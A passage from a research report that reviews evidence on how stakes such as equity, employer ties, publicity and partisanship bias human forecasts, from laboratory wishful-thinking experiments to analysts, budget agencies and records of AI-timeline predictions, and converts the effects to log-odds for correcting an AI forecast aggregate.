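Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, looked for the bias in seven experiments. In the first four, people estimated the chance of drawing a given color from a grid or a jar of beads, and their estimates were no higher when that color would win them money than when it would lose them money. In the next two, people read stories about rivals, such as firms bidding for a contract. Making one rival more appealing did not raise its judged chance of winning, though promising readers a prize if that rival won had a slight effect. In the last experiment, people judged whether the Dow Jones index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Those who would win a prize if it did gave no higher probability than those who would win if it didn't.

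Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that people's desires influence which evidence comes to mind, but not how they judge a fixed body of evidence. If so, the bias should be small in the laboratory, where the experimenter supplies the evidence, and larger among people who spend years choosing what to read.

Some of what looks like wishful thinking may be caused only by attention. In *Predicting World Cup results* (2007), Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar promised people money if a randomly chosen football team won its next match. They gave that team a higher chance of winning than did people who would profit if its opponent won. But when the researchers drew attention to one team without offering a prize, people raised their estimate of its chances by a very similar amount. An engineer who spends all day thinking about AI succeeding might therefore still give high forecasts after selling every share.

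Krizan and Windschitl's review of 17 reports of experiments finds that the size of the bias depends heavily on the form of the answer. In games of chance, researchers usually asked people to predict, yes or no, whether they would draw a marked card. The odds of a yes were 2.26 times as high when the card would win something as when it would lose something, averaged over 12 samples and 841 people. When researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead, the average effect over nine samples was practically zero.

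The likely reason is that someone who knows half the cards are marked can answer 50% when asked for a probability, while a yes-or-no prediction forces a guess, which their wishes can decide. Asking for probabilities gives less protection against this bias when people can't work out the right answer from the makeup of a deck. In five experiments on more realistic events, mostly contests between people, wishes had a small effect on stated probabilities, averaging a fifth of a standard deviation. The effects varied widely between experiments, and one was in the opposite direction.

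In two of these five experiments, Price (2000) divided people into two arbitrary teams and asked them how likely each team's player was to throw a dart closer to the bull's-eye. People gave their own team's player a probability 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other team did, although they had known their teammates for only a few minutes.

More recent studies of these effects have had mixed results. Vosgerau (2010) argued in *How prevalent is wishful thinking* that people mistake the arousal that comes with a stake for a sign that the event is likely, which would make both good and bad outcomes seem more probable. De Molière and Harris (2016) could not reproduce earlier findings that stakes affect judged likelihood, and their pooled analysis favored the hypothesis of no effect.

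In *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, published by the Institute for Replication, Borghi and Shankar (2025) checked five experiments behind the claim that wishful thinking is compatible with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs. The first three results held up when they put back participants who had failed attention checks. They could not find the data for the fourth experiment and reproduced the fifth only in part. Because they reanalyzed existing data, their check doesn't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

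### Litigants, hired experts and auditors

A job gives people a side as well as a financial stake. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied the effect of having a side with a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned participants to represent the motorcyclist or the driver. Participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and predicted what a judge had awarded after reading the same pages. Both sides knew they had identical information, and they earned more for accurate predictions. The motorcyclist's side still predicted higher awards than the driver's side.

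When participants learned their role before reading the case, the two sides' predictions differed by about $18,600. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $6,900, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%. The stake was the same in both conditions, so most of the bias must have arisen while people were reading. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) likewise concludes that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. According to Spamann, half an hour of preparation was enough to produce the effect, and Hippel and Hoeppner replicated it in 2019.

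The aggregator should therefore record when a forecaster acquired each stake. Someone who learned about AI while working at an AI company has read most of the evidence as an employee. Joe Carlsmith had formed many of his views on AI risk before he joined Anthropic. The experimental evidence suggests that his new equity will distort those earlier views less than it distorts how he reads later evidence.

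Professional training doesn't remove the effect of being assigned to a side. Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk scales. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defense had. The prosecution's experts gave higher risk scores, by as much as 0.85 of a standard deviation, and the gap was larger on the scale that required more judgment. However, these experts may have wanted to please a client who could hire them again, so the result could reflect both motivated reasoning and strategic reporting.

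An experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) separates the two better. Participants valued a company while playing its buyer, its seller or an auditor working for one of them. The auditors' valuations favored their client even in private, when they had a clear incentive to be objective, which suggests that they believed their own figures.

In the coin-jar experiment, by contrast, advisers exaggerated much more in public than in private. Valuing a company leaves more room for argument than estimating a jar of coins, which may be why self-deception accounted for more of the bias when advisers valued a company.

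### Accuracy payments, vague evidence and the opposing case

Paying people to be accurate has mostly failed to reduce the bias. Mayraz raised the largest possible accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 in some sessions, and the gap between farmers and bakers went from £298 to £645. That increase could easily be chance, but the data do not fit a gap that shrinks in proportion to the bonus. Engelmann and colleagues raised their bonus by factors of 20 to 200. Participants spent longer on their answers and reported concentrating harder, but in the first three experiments their bias did not shrink. The same article cites work by Simmons and Massey in which payments of up to $50 did not correct football fans' optimism about their own team.

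The exception came in the fourth experiment, where people had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, and could count them if they wanted to. Among those who sometimes counted, a higher bonus reduced the bias, and the few who always counted showed very little bias at either level of pay. Payment seems to reduce bias when it leads people to collect better evidence. A forecaster who stands to earn money on next year's benchmark score can study the trend, but no comparable evidence is available for a forecast of AGI by 2045.

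Vague evidence increases the bias. Mayraz split the 12 charts by how confident students were in predicting them. The predictions of the two groups of students differed by £269 on the charts with higher confidence and by £635 on the others. In all four main experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, the bias was larger when the patterns were harder to identify.

Stakes may bias people less when they have no evidence to distort. Krizan and Windschitl describe an experiment by Klein (1999) in which people would win $15 if a particular contestant beat another over ten rounds. The prize made them more optimistic only if they had first learned who won the opening round. One round is weak evidence about the final result, but it gave people a basis for optimism. A new AI demonstration often provides similarly weak evidence.

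The exact wording of "consider the opposite" instructions, which prompt people to think about why they might be wrong, appears to matter. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* reports that when Loewenstein's team had participants write an essay from the other side's point of view, it did not work, but listing the weaknesses in their own case did help. The article describes the benefit as slight, while Spamann's review says that in the 1997 experiment listing weaknesses eliminated the bias and the resulting failed settlements.

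The exercise may work less well on practicing lawyers. Mondaq's *Do Lawyers Experience Unconscious Bias in Evaluating Client Positions* describes research by Jeklic, who concluded that lawyers' bias toward their own side resists such interventions. Asking forecasters to list the weaknesses in their own argument is worth the few minutes it takes, but the aggregator should not assume that it has removed the bias.

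### The results in log-odds

Several of these results can be converted to log-odds, the scale that the correction will use. Assuming that two groups with opposite stakes have moved the same distance from a neutral position, each group's shift is half the gap between them.

In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, accuracy of 78.1% corresponds to log-odds of 1.27 and accuracy of 69.8% to 0.84. The gap is 0.43, and the shift is half of that, about 0.22. For yes-or-no predictions in games of chance, the logarithm of the odds ratio of 2.26 is 0.82, and half of that gives a shift of 0.41. For Price's dart contests, the figure in the table depends on the assumption that the two teams' answers lay equally far on either side of 50%.

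Converting Mayraz's result to log-odds requires a stronger assumption, because students predicted prices instead of giving probabilities. Their predictions for a given chart had a standard deviation of roughly £1,680. If each student's own uncertainty was about that large, a shift of £226 (half the gap) would raise the student's probability of an above-average price from 50% to about 55%, an increase of 0.21 in log-odds.

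| Result | Type of answer | Shift in log-odds | What 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krizan and Windschitl, games of chance | Yes or no | 0.41 | 27% |
| Engelmann and colleagues, four experiments | Choice of two patterns | 0.22 | 24% |
| Mayraz, wheat prices | Predicted price | about 0.21 | 24% |
| Price, dart contests | Probability | 0.06 to 0.20 | 21% to 23% |
| Engelmann and colleagues, shocks only | Probability | 0.06 | 21% |
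| Krizan and Windschitl, games of chance | Probability | 0.00 | 20% |

Based on their confidence ratings, participants in the shock experiment put the chance that they had seen a dangerous pattern at 48.6% on average, when the true rate was 50%. This figure probably understates the shift, because averaging hides changes in answers already close to 0% or 100%.

Shifts tend to be smaller when people state probabilities, which is encouraging because most AI surveys ask for them. Even so, in the first section's example, a shift of 0.2 shared by the whole panel would be twice the noise left after averaging 100 forecasters.

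### What carries over to AI forecasts

Forecasts about advanced AI have the features that made the bias larger. The evidence is ambiguous, since an impressive demonstration and a failed product can appear in the same week, and forecasters choose which to read about. Feedback is also slow. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishes when they expect someone to check their answer, but no one can check a forecast for the 2040s for many years. The most reassuring result, the lack of any effect on stated probabilities in games of chance, comes from tasks where people could work out the correct probability or see it directly, which no one can do for AGI.

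However, the stakes were small and brief. Mayraz's students could earn at most £12 from the price of wheat, in a session of about an hour, whereas many Anthropic employees hold equity worth millions of dollars and may keep it for years.

The experiments give little evidence of how the bias changes with the size of the stake. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10 pence to £5, the bias grew by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Mayraz found roughly half the gap when the stakes were half as large, but had too few students to rule out no change. Shareholders may be no more biased than the students were if the size of the stake hardly matters, but the laboratory figures are far too low for them if bias grows in proportion to the stake. An experiment with stakes as large as shareholders' would settle this, but ethics committees are unlikely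 to approve one.

The participants also differ from AI forecasters. Most were students or online workers, and none had colleagues who shared their position or an earlier public forecast to defend. The forensic experts are a closer match, and their bias was large. Confidence doesn't seem to reduce the bias. The gap was £628 among the more confident half of Mayraz's students and £276 among the less confident half, although that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

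A reasonable starting guess is therefore that a strong outcome stake shifts a forecast by about 0.2 in log-odds, in the direction the register predicts. The range should include zero, because several careful experiments found no effect, and should extend past 0.4, because real stakes last for years. The next check looks at professionals whose forecasts can be compared with outcomes.

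## Judging the size of the bias: professional forecasters in other fields

Many professional forecasters have held large stakes for whole careers, and enough of their forecasts have resolved to compare with outcomes. Nobody assigned these stakes at random, so researchers look for comparisons that keep most other things the same, such as two analysts who rate the same company, or one bank before and after a penalty.

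### Company analysts and their employers

Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings and rate their shares as "buy", "hold" or "sell". Many of these firms belong to investment banks, which also earn fees by underwriting share offerings (pricing the new shares and finding buyers). A harsh rating can lose the bank a client. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) quotes a Morgan Stanley memo from the early 1990s that set out a policy of making no "negative or controversial comments about our clients". It also reports that analysts who helped to attract underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as other analysts'.

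Michaely and Womack followed 391 American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. Within a year of the offerings, analysts issued 214 new "buy" recommendations on these companies, 112 from the bank that had led that company's offering and 102 from other brokers. The table shows the average returns on the recommended shares, minus the returns on companies of similar size.

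| Period | Recommended by the underwriter | Recommended by other brokers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From the recommendation to 12 months later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is when a client most wants help. Investors may have discounted this advice a little, although the three-day difference in returns could be due to chance. Any discount was far too small, because the gap in returns after 12 months was about 18 percentage points.

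Michaely and Womack tested whether weaker analysts at the underwriting banks could explain the gap by comparing each broker's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other banks' clients. At 12 of the 14 largest brokers, the recommendations of other banks' clients did better. Selection is harder to rule out, because a company may hire the bank whose analyst already admires it. O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005) found that analysts with banking ties were slower to downgrade a company and quicker to upgrade it from "hold". Pressure from the bank would produce this pattern, but a sincere admirer might also be slow to downgrade.

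Employers also rewarded optimism directly. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, used the records of 12,336 analysts from 1983 to 2000 to track moves to more and less prestigious firms. They scored each analyst on accuracy and on how often their earnings forecasts were above the average of other analysts' forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely than others to move up and 38% less likely to move down. About 2.7% of analysts moved up each year, so the optimists' chance was roughly 5%.

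Accuracy helped too, but less: the most accurate tenth of analysts were 52% more likely to move up. Poor accuracy did less harm to the careers of analysts who covered shares their own firm had underwritten, and accuracy mattered less during the stock market boom of 1996 to 2000 than before.

These figures measure the reward for optimism, not the bias itself, but they show how a selection effect can grow inside an organization. Even if no analyst distorts a forecast, a firm that promotes optimists will end up with them in its senior jobs, and journalists and survey organizers call the people in those jobs.

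### What the 2003 settlement changed

In 2003 and 2004, US regulators settled with 12 banks over biased research. The banks paid fines and had to separate their analysts from their investment bankers. Around the same time, the industry's own regulatory bodies introduced similar rules for every firm. Banks outside the settlement faced new rules without being punished, which makes them a useful comparison.

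*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) summarizes a study by Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller of recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They compared each analyst's rating of a company with the median rating from all analysts who covered it. Before the settlement, analysts at both the 12 punished banks and the other banks gave higher ratings to companies that did business with their employer. Afterwards, this bias fell by as much as 81% at the punished banks but remained strong at the others.

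Most of the bias that remained at the punished banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Their replacements showed none, and by the end of the period the bias had disappeared. Some analysts apparently kept their habits after the incentive had weakened. Former employees of AI companies may do the same, which is another reason to record past employers in the register of stakes.

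The settlement's special restrictions ended after the SEC, the US securities regulator, consented in late 2025 and a federal court approved. Robert Cook, who heads FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, defends the decision in *Time to Move On*, arguing that rules for the whole industry have replaced the restrictions. Under these rules, bankers may not review draft research or influence analysts' pay. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* to losing the requirement that a chaperone attend every conversation between analysts and bankers.

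Cook is defending rules that FINRA wrote, and Larocque's study found that the early industry-wide rules did little at banks that had escaped punishment. But regulators have since strengthened the rules. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* reports that a more recent study of analysts' top picks found research had become cleaner in the 20 years after the settlement, though not every investor had benefited.

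The settlement did not remove analysts' stakes in their next job. Horton, Serafeim and Wu, in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, studied analysts who forecast the earnings of banks, some of which might later hire them. An analyst's first forecast of the year for a possible future employer was relatively optimistic, and the last was relatively pessimistic. A low final forecast helps a bank because its results can then beat expectations. The same analysts did not show this pattern for banks that were unlikely to hire them, so general optimism cannot explain it. The pattern became stronger after the settlement.

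The same stake can bias long-term and short-term forecasts in opposite directions. A researcher who hopes to join an AI company might give an early date for AGI but a cautious forecast for the company's next model, if the company wants that model to exceed expectations.

### Economists and publicity

Economists who forecast growth for a living often work for firms that want their name in the newspapers. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, built a model in which every forecaster has the same information and still has a reason to disagree in public. A forecaster who predicts growth of x can expect to earn

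base pay − s(µ − x)² + bP·f(x)/n(x)

Here µ is the average outcome that everyone expects, and s is how heavily the employer penalizes error. P is the value of the publicity that goes to whoever is right, and b is how strongly the forecaster's pay depends on that publicity. The probability that growth will equal x is f(x). The number of forecasters who predict x is n(x), and they share the publicity if they are right.

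Forecasters who place no value on publicity all predict the expected outcome, µ. If they care only about publicity, they leave crowded predictions for emptier ones until the probability of each outcome, divided by the number of forecasters predicting it, is the same everywhere. The forecasts then have the same distribution as the possible outcomes. For example, if 50 such economists all believe there is a 10% chance of zero growth, five of them will predict it, although none of them thinks it is the most likely result.

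Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 organizations gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. They expected industrial companies, which use forecasts for their own planning, to care most about accuracy, and independent consultants to care most about publicity. The companies' forecasts differed from the consensus (the average forecast) by an average of 0.37 percentage points, and the consultants' differed by 0.82 points. Consultants may also have used more unusual methods, so publicity may not explain the whole difference.

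The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it. In the first section's model, publicity therefore added noise rather than shared bias, and averaging removed most of that noise. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 organizations with long records.

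This result may not carry over to AGI. In the model, whoever turns out to be right gets the publicity, so forecasters have an incentive to spread out in both directions. AGI forecasts will go unscored for years, and in the meantime the most striking ones will get the attention. If journalists find early dates more striking than late ones, the desire for publicity will make the average forecast earlier as well as widen the spread.

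### Toward the crowd or away from it

Career incentives can also make forecasters imitate each other. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced company analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even after allowing for accuracy, over bold forecasts that differed from the consensus.

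Owen Lamont found in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* that forecasters' predictions became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. His data came from *Business Week*'s annual survey and covered 118 economists and 15 economic models from 1971 to 1992. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), each additional ten years of experience moved a forecast of economic growth another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus. Economists who stayed with one employer changed little. Most of the movement came from 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names, so ownership and the need for publicity probably mattered more than age.

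One explanation for both results is that forecasters who can easily be fired stay close to the consensus, while those whose business depends on their personal reputation move away from it. If this is right, experience should have less effect when forecasts are anonymous.

Stark's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's analysis on a survey that does not publish forecasters' names, and the results contradicted Lamont's. The paper points to a difference in how the two surveys work. *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?* makes the same comparison and notes that one might expect anonymity to weaken strategic behavior.

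However, anonymity may protect against bias less than it appears to. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, studied the same anonymous survey and noted that its participants also answer surveys that publish their names. For convenience, they tend to give the same figure to both, so whatever distorts the public forecast also distorts the anonymous one.

Gemmi and Valchev looked for strategic behavior by separating news that everyone sees, such as the last survey's consensus, from news that only one forecaster sees, such as the latest result from their own model. Forecasters who want to stand out will give too little weight to the shared news and too much to their own, and those who want to blend in will do the reverse. The forecasters in the study gave too little weight to the shared news and too much to everything else, which is consistent with wanting to stand out. The Federal Reserve's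 internal forecasts, which it keeps private for five years, showed neither error. The Fed's staff also have more resources than most forecasters, so secrecy may not be the only reason.

Gemmi and Valchev estimated what the forecasters really believed and concluded that the forecasters' true disagreement was 20% to 80% smaller than their published disagreement. The published consensus was also more precise than the average of their true beliefs would have been, because exaggerating private information gives it more weight in the average, where individual errors cancel out.

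The spread of answers on an AI panel is therefore a poor measure of how much its members disagree. Well-known independent forecasters may exaggerate their differences, while junior academics and company staff may hide theirs. The aggregator should find out whose forecasts appear under their names and whether the anonymous members have already published a figure elsewhere.

### Companies that gain from a weak or strong currency

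A Japanese exporter earns more in yen when the yen is weak, and an importer pays less when it is strong. *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations* (Ito 1990) used two years of forecasts of the yen-dollar exchange rate from 44 institutions. Exporters expected a weaker yen than the other institutions did, and importers expected a stronger one. The Japan Center for International Finance collected the forecasts every two weeks (Ito 1988, an earlier version of the paper), so each institution answered many times and the differences between them were unlikely to be chance.

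Takatoshi Ito called these "wishful expectations". The term may be unfair to some forecasters, since exporters and importers also hear different news. Laster and colleagues point out that the results do not show whether the bias was unconscious or a response to what employers wanted.

The finding is still valuable because the two groups had opposite outcome stakes in the same number. AI forecasting has few such pairs, since almost every company that follows AI closely enough to forecast it would gain from faster progress. Laster and colleagues found no similar pattern in growth forecasts, but they warn that their data did not divide neatly into organizations that gained from growth and those that didn't.

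### Governments and large projects

A government that forecasts strong growth can promise more spending without forecasting a larger deficit. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. On average, forecasts of economic growth were too high by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, 1.1 points two years ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. Budget forecasts were also too optimistic, by an average of 0.2% of national income one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead.

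Part of this error was bad luck, since the data include the 2008 financial crisis, which few people predicted. Private forecasters faced the same crisis, so comparing governments with them better isolates the effect of having a stake. In *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (2016), Frankel and Schreger found that governments were generally more optimistic than private forecasters. Euro area governments had agreed to keep deficits below 3% of national income, and from 1999 to 2007 they avoided forecasting deficits above that limit, even when they went on to exceed it. Private forecasters did not avoid such forecasts.

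Official budget forecasts seem to be less biased when someone independent of the government makes them. *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) found less bias in euro countries where an independent institution provided budget forecasts. Chile asks panels of outside experts to estimate the economy's long-run growth and the future price of copper, its main export, and Frankel found no upward bias in its official forecasts. Governments that accept independent forecasters may already be more careful with money, so some of the difference could be a selection effect.

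Promoters of large transport projects gain from low cost estimates, because a project that looks cheap is easier to get approved. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compares the estimated and actual costs of 258 projects. Costs exceeded the estimates by 28% on average, with overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. Almost nine projects in ten cost more than the estimate, and the errors had not shrunk in 70 years.

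Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that promoters were lying. They argued that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost, and that planners would learn from them. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) objected that the comparison starts from early estimates and that projects often grow afterwards. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed that a selection effect could produce the same pattern. If governments approve the projects that look cheapest, they will tend to pick those with accidentally low estimates, even if every estimate is honest.

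The same problem can arise with AI forecasts. If a newspaper reports the most exciting of 20 honest forecasts, that forecast will probably be too exciting. An aggregator who collects forecasts from the press inherits this bias and can't detect it from a register of the forecasters' stakes.

Passenger forecasts suggest that stakes matter as well. In a second study (2005), Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that rail projects attracted on average about half the passengers planners had predicted, while traffic on new roads was about 10% higher than predicted. Rail promoters usually need high passenger forecasts to win public money. Selection could explain some of the rail result too, but the contrast with roads is large.

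In reference class forecasting, the forecaster chooses a group of similar finished projects, works out how far each one exceeded its estimate, and applies that record to the new project. This avoids relying on the promoter's judgment of what makes the project special. A 2004 review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh used this method. The promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million, or £320 million with an allowance for surprises. Half of earlier rail projects had exceeded their estimates by 40% or more, and a fifth had exceeded them by more than 57%. The tram line therefore needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and about £400 million for an 80% chance.

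The city eventually opened a single line, made from parts of two planned routes, for £776 million. The project had changed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that even a corrected estimate can be far too low.

Since there is no record of finished AGI projects to use as a reference class, the aggregator can instead use past forecasts and check how far off similar people were about earlier AI milestones. The choice of class can also be biased, since someone who expects rapid progress will want to compare AGI with recent benchmarks, while a skeptic will prefer nuclear fusion. It is safer to choose the class before seeing which way it moves the estimate.

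### Party allegiance and ideology

Credit analysts judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and their politics seem to affect their ratings. In *Partisan Professionals*, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2021) matched American analysts with voter registration records and found that those who did not belong to the president's party lowered ratings more often. Differences between companies could not explain this, because they compared analysts from different parties who were rating the same company in the same quarter. The ratings of Democratic and Republican analysts also diverged sharply around the 2016 presidential election.

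Economists show a similar pattern. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) identified the party allegiance of economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey. When a Republican was president, Republican economists forecast growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher, relative to Democratic economists, and their forecasts became less accurate. They found no such bias in forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. They suggest that growth is harder to predict, which leaves more room for prior beliefs.

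We can roughly convert this gap to log-odds. Gemmi and Valchev report that errors in the average forecast of real growth have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. If each party's economists moved by half of a 0.35-point gap, the stated probability of above-average growth would change from 50% to about 54%, or 0.17 in log-odds. That is close to the 0.2 that the laboratory experiments suggest, although these forecasters were professionals answering under their own names.

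Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that left-wing and right-wing experts were about equally accurate, as were optimists and pessimists. Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates on political and economic events from 284 experts over about two decades. His findings don't necessarily contradict the results above, because two equally accurate camps can both be biased. If one camp's forecasts are too high and the other's are too low by the same amount, both will get similar scores.

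The experts' style of thinking mattered more for their accuracy than their opinions did. Those who explained everything with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily. Colvin (2006) emphasizes in *Ditch the 'Experts'* that the more famous experts were also less accurate. Fame may not have caused this, since television producers may prefer guests with one big theory and no doubts.

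Experts whose predictions had failed often told Tetlock they had almost been right or that only the timing was off. The second excuse is especially convenient for someone who predicted AGI by a certain year.

### Medical research

Drug trials show what a financial stake can do to trained people who follow a written method, though the evidence concerns research conclusions rather than forecasts. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favorable results and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. Standard checks of research quality did not explain the difference.

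Companies may fund trials mainly when they expect their product to win, which would partly explain why industry-funded trials report better results. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs that had different sponsors, to reduce this selection effect. A drug appeared 36% more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. The gap shrank as more researchers had to register their trials in advance, which makes unfavorable results harder to hide.

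Forecasts can disappear in the same way, if a company or institute publishes only the internal estimate it likes.

### When the interested forecaster knows more

Analysts at an underwriting bank have spent months examining the client's business, so they could be better informed as well as biased. Michaely and Womack tested this. If underwriters' analysts had better information, their "buy" recommendations should have moved prices more and earned higher returns than other brokers' recommendations, but they earned much lower returns.

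*Conflict or Credibility* argues that research by analysts with conflicts of interest still helped investors, because a bank could use it to share good news that was legally risky to state in the offering documents. The returns on the 1990 and 1991 offerings are hard to reconcile with this argument. Some of the recommendations may have carried information, but on average the bias outweighed it.

In two studies of earnings forecasts, however, biased analysts were at least as accurate as others. Michaely and Womack cite a 1995 study by Dugar and Nathan, in which analysts with banking ties gave more optimistic forecasts that were, on average, as accurate as those of other analysts. Ke and Yu (2006) studied analysts who started the year with optimistic forecasts and ended it with pessimistic ones, which pleased the managers of the companies they covered. These analysts' forecasts were more accurate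 than other analysts', and their employers were less likely to fire them. Ke and Yu infer that grateful managers gave them better access to private information.

The difference probably comes from how soon someone can check the answer. A company publishes its earnings within months, so a large error in an earnings forecast is soon obvious. A "buy" recommendation has no deadline, so an analyst can defend it for years. Better information may therefore outweigh the effect of a personal stake on precise, short-term questions, but not on vague, long-term ones.

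On this reading, an AI company employee's forecast of next year's benchmark scores should get more weight than the same person's forecast of AGI. The evidence comes from one industry, where analysts could trade favors with managers, and the reading still needs to be tested on AI forecasts that have resolved.

### Comparing the fields

The bias sizes in the table are in different units, so averaging them would be meaningless. The last column gives a judgment of how closely each case resembles AI forecasting, based on how soon outcomes arrive, who gains from the forecast and how open the evidence is to interpretation.

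| Field | Kind of stake | Direction | Size | What reduced it | Likeness to AI forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recommendations | Employer's fees and own career | Up | 12-month returns about 18 points lower than on other brokers' picks | Punishing particular banks, by up to 81% | High for company staff, though share prices give faster feedback |
| Economists' growth forecasts | Publicity | Away from the consensus, both ways | 0.82 points from the consensus, against 0.37 for industrial companies | Averaging | High for public figures, but AGI forecasts go unscored for longer |
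| Yen forecasts | Trading profits | Toward the rate that helps the company | Consistent gap between exporters and importers | No remedy tested | Medium, because AI has few groups with opposite stakes |
| Official growth forecasts | Political promises | Up | 0.4 points at one year, 1.8 at three | Independent forecasters | High, because the bias grows with the horizon |
| Rail projects | Approval and funding | Costs down, passengers up | Costs 45% over the estimate, passengers about half the forecast | Reference class forecasting, with limited evidence | Medium, because AGI has no finished projects to compare |
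| Party allegiance | Ideology | Up under one's own president | 0.3 to 0.4 points of growth | No remedy tested, but absent for easier questions | High, because AI evidence is also ambiguous |
| Drug trials | Sponsor's sales | Toward the sponsor's product | Favorable conclusions 34% more likely | Registering trials in advance | Low, because these are conclusions and not forecasts |

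## What the records of AI forecasts show about stakes

Researchers who collect AI forecasts have almost never asked the forecasters what they stood to gain, so most comparisons use a rough substitute for a stake, such as the forecaster's age, employer or field of research.

### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed that people tend to expect exciting future technologies to arrive just before their own deaths, supposedly because they hope the technology will save them. He named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

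The original evidence is thin. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that Maes collected public predictions that people would one day copy their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn 70. The two reportedly matched in every case, but nobody kept the data, and Kelly heard the story from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Kelly's own small search showed only that many people expected a technological singularity (runaway change driven by AI) within their lifetimes, which a 25-year-old can expect without any wishful thinking.

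Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of predictions going back to the 1950s to test the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. For 55 predictions of human-level AI, they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About nine would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around that point.

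AI Impacts used a version of the same data to compare predictors' ages with the number of years they expected to wait. Under the law, older people should expect a much shorter wait. The correlation was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation.

Both tests check whether predicted dates bunch near the end of the forecaster's life, so they could miss a weaker effect, such as hope moving a young researcher's date from 2090 to 2060. AI Impacts also notes that human-level AI wouldn't directly save anyone from death, so the law might still hold for predictions about mind copying. The hope of a longer life keeps its plus sign in the register of stakes, but these records give no reason to think its effect is large.

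Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts predicted nearly the same dates. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet column behind this comparison recorded how each prediction was justified, not who made it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. The error doesn't affect the lifetime test, which doesn't depend on that column.

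Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictors' real occupations. AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. A date in that range makes the predictor's work look important but is too distant to embarrass them soon. A report stake would produce this pattern, but so could sincere belief, since people who expect AGI in 20 years have a good reason to work on it. Armstrong also warned that the data were very sparse.

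### The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers

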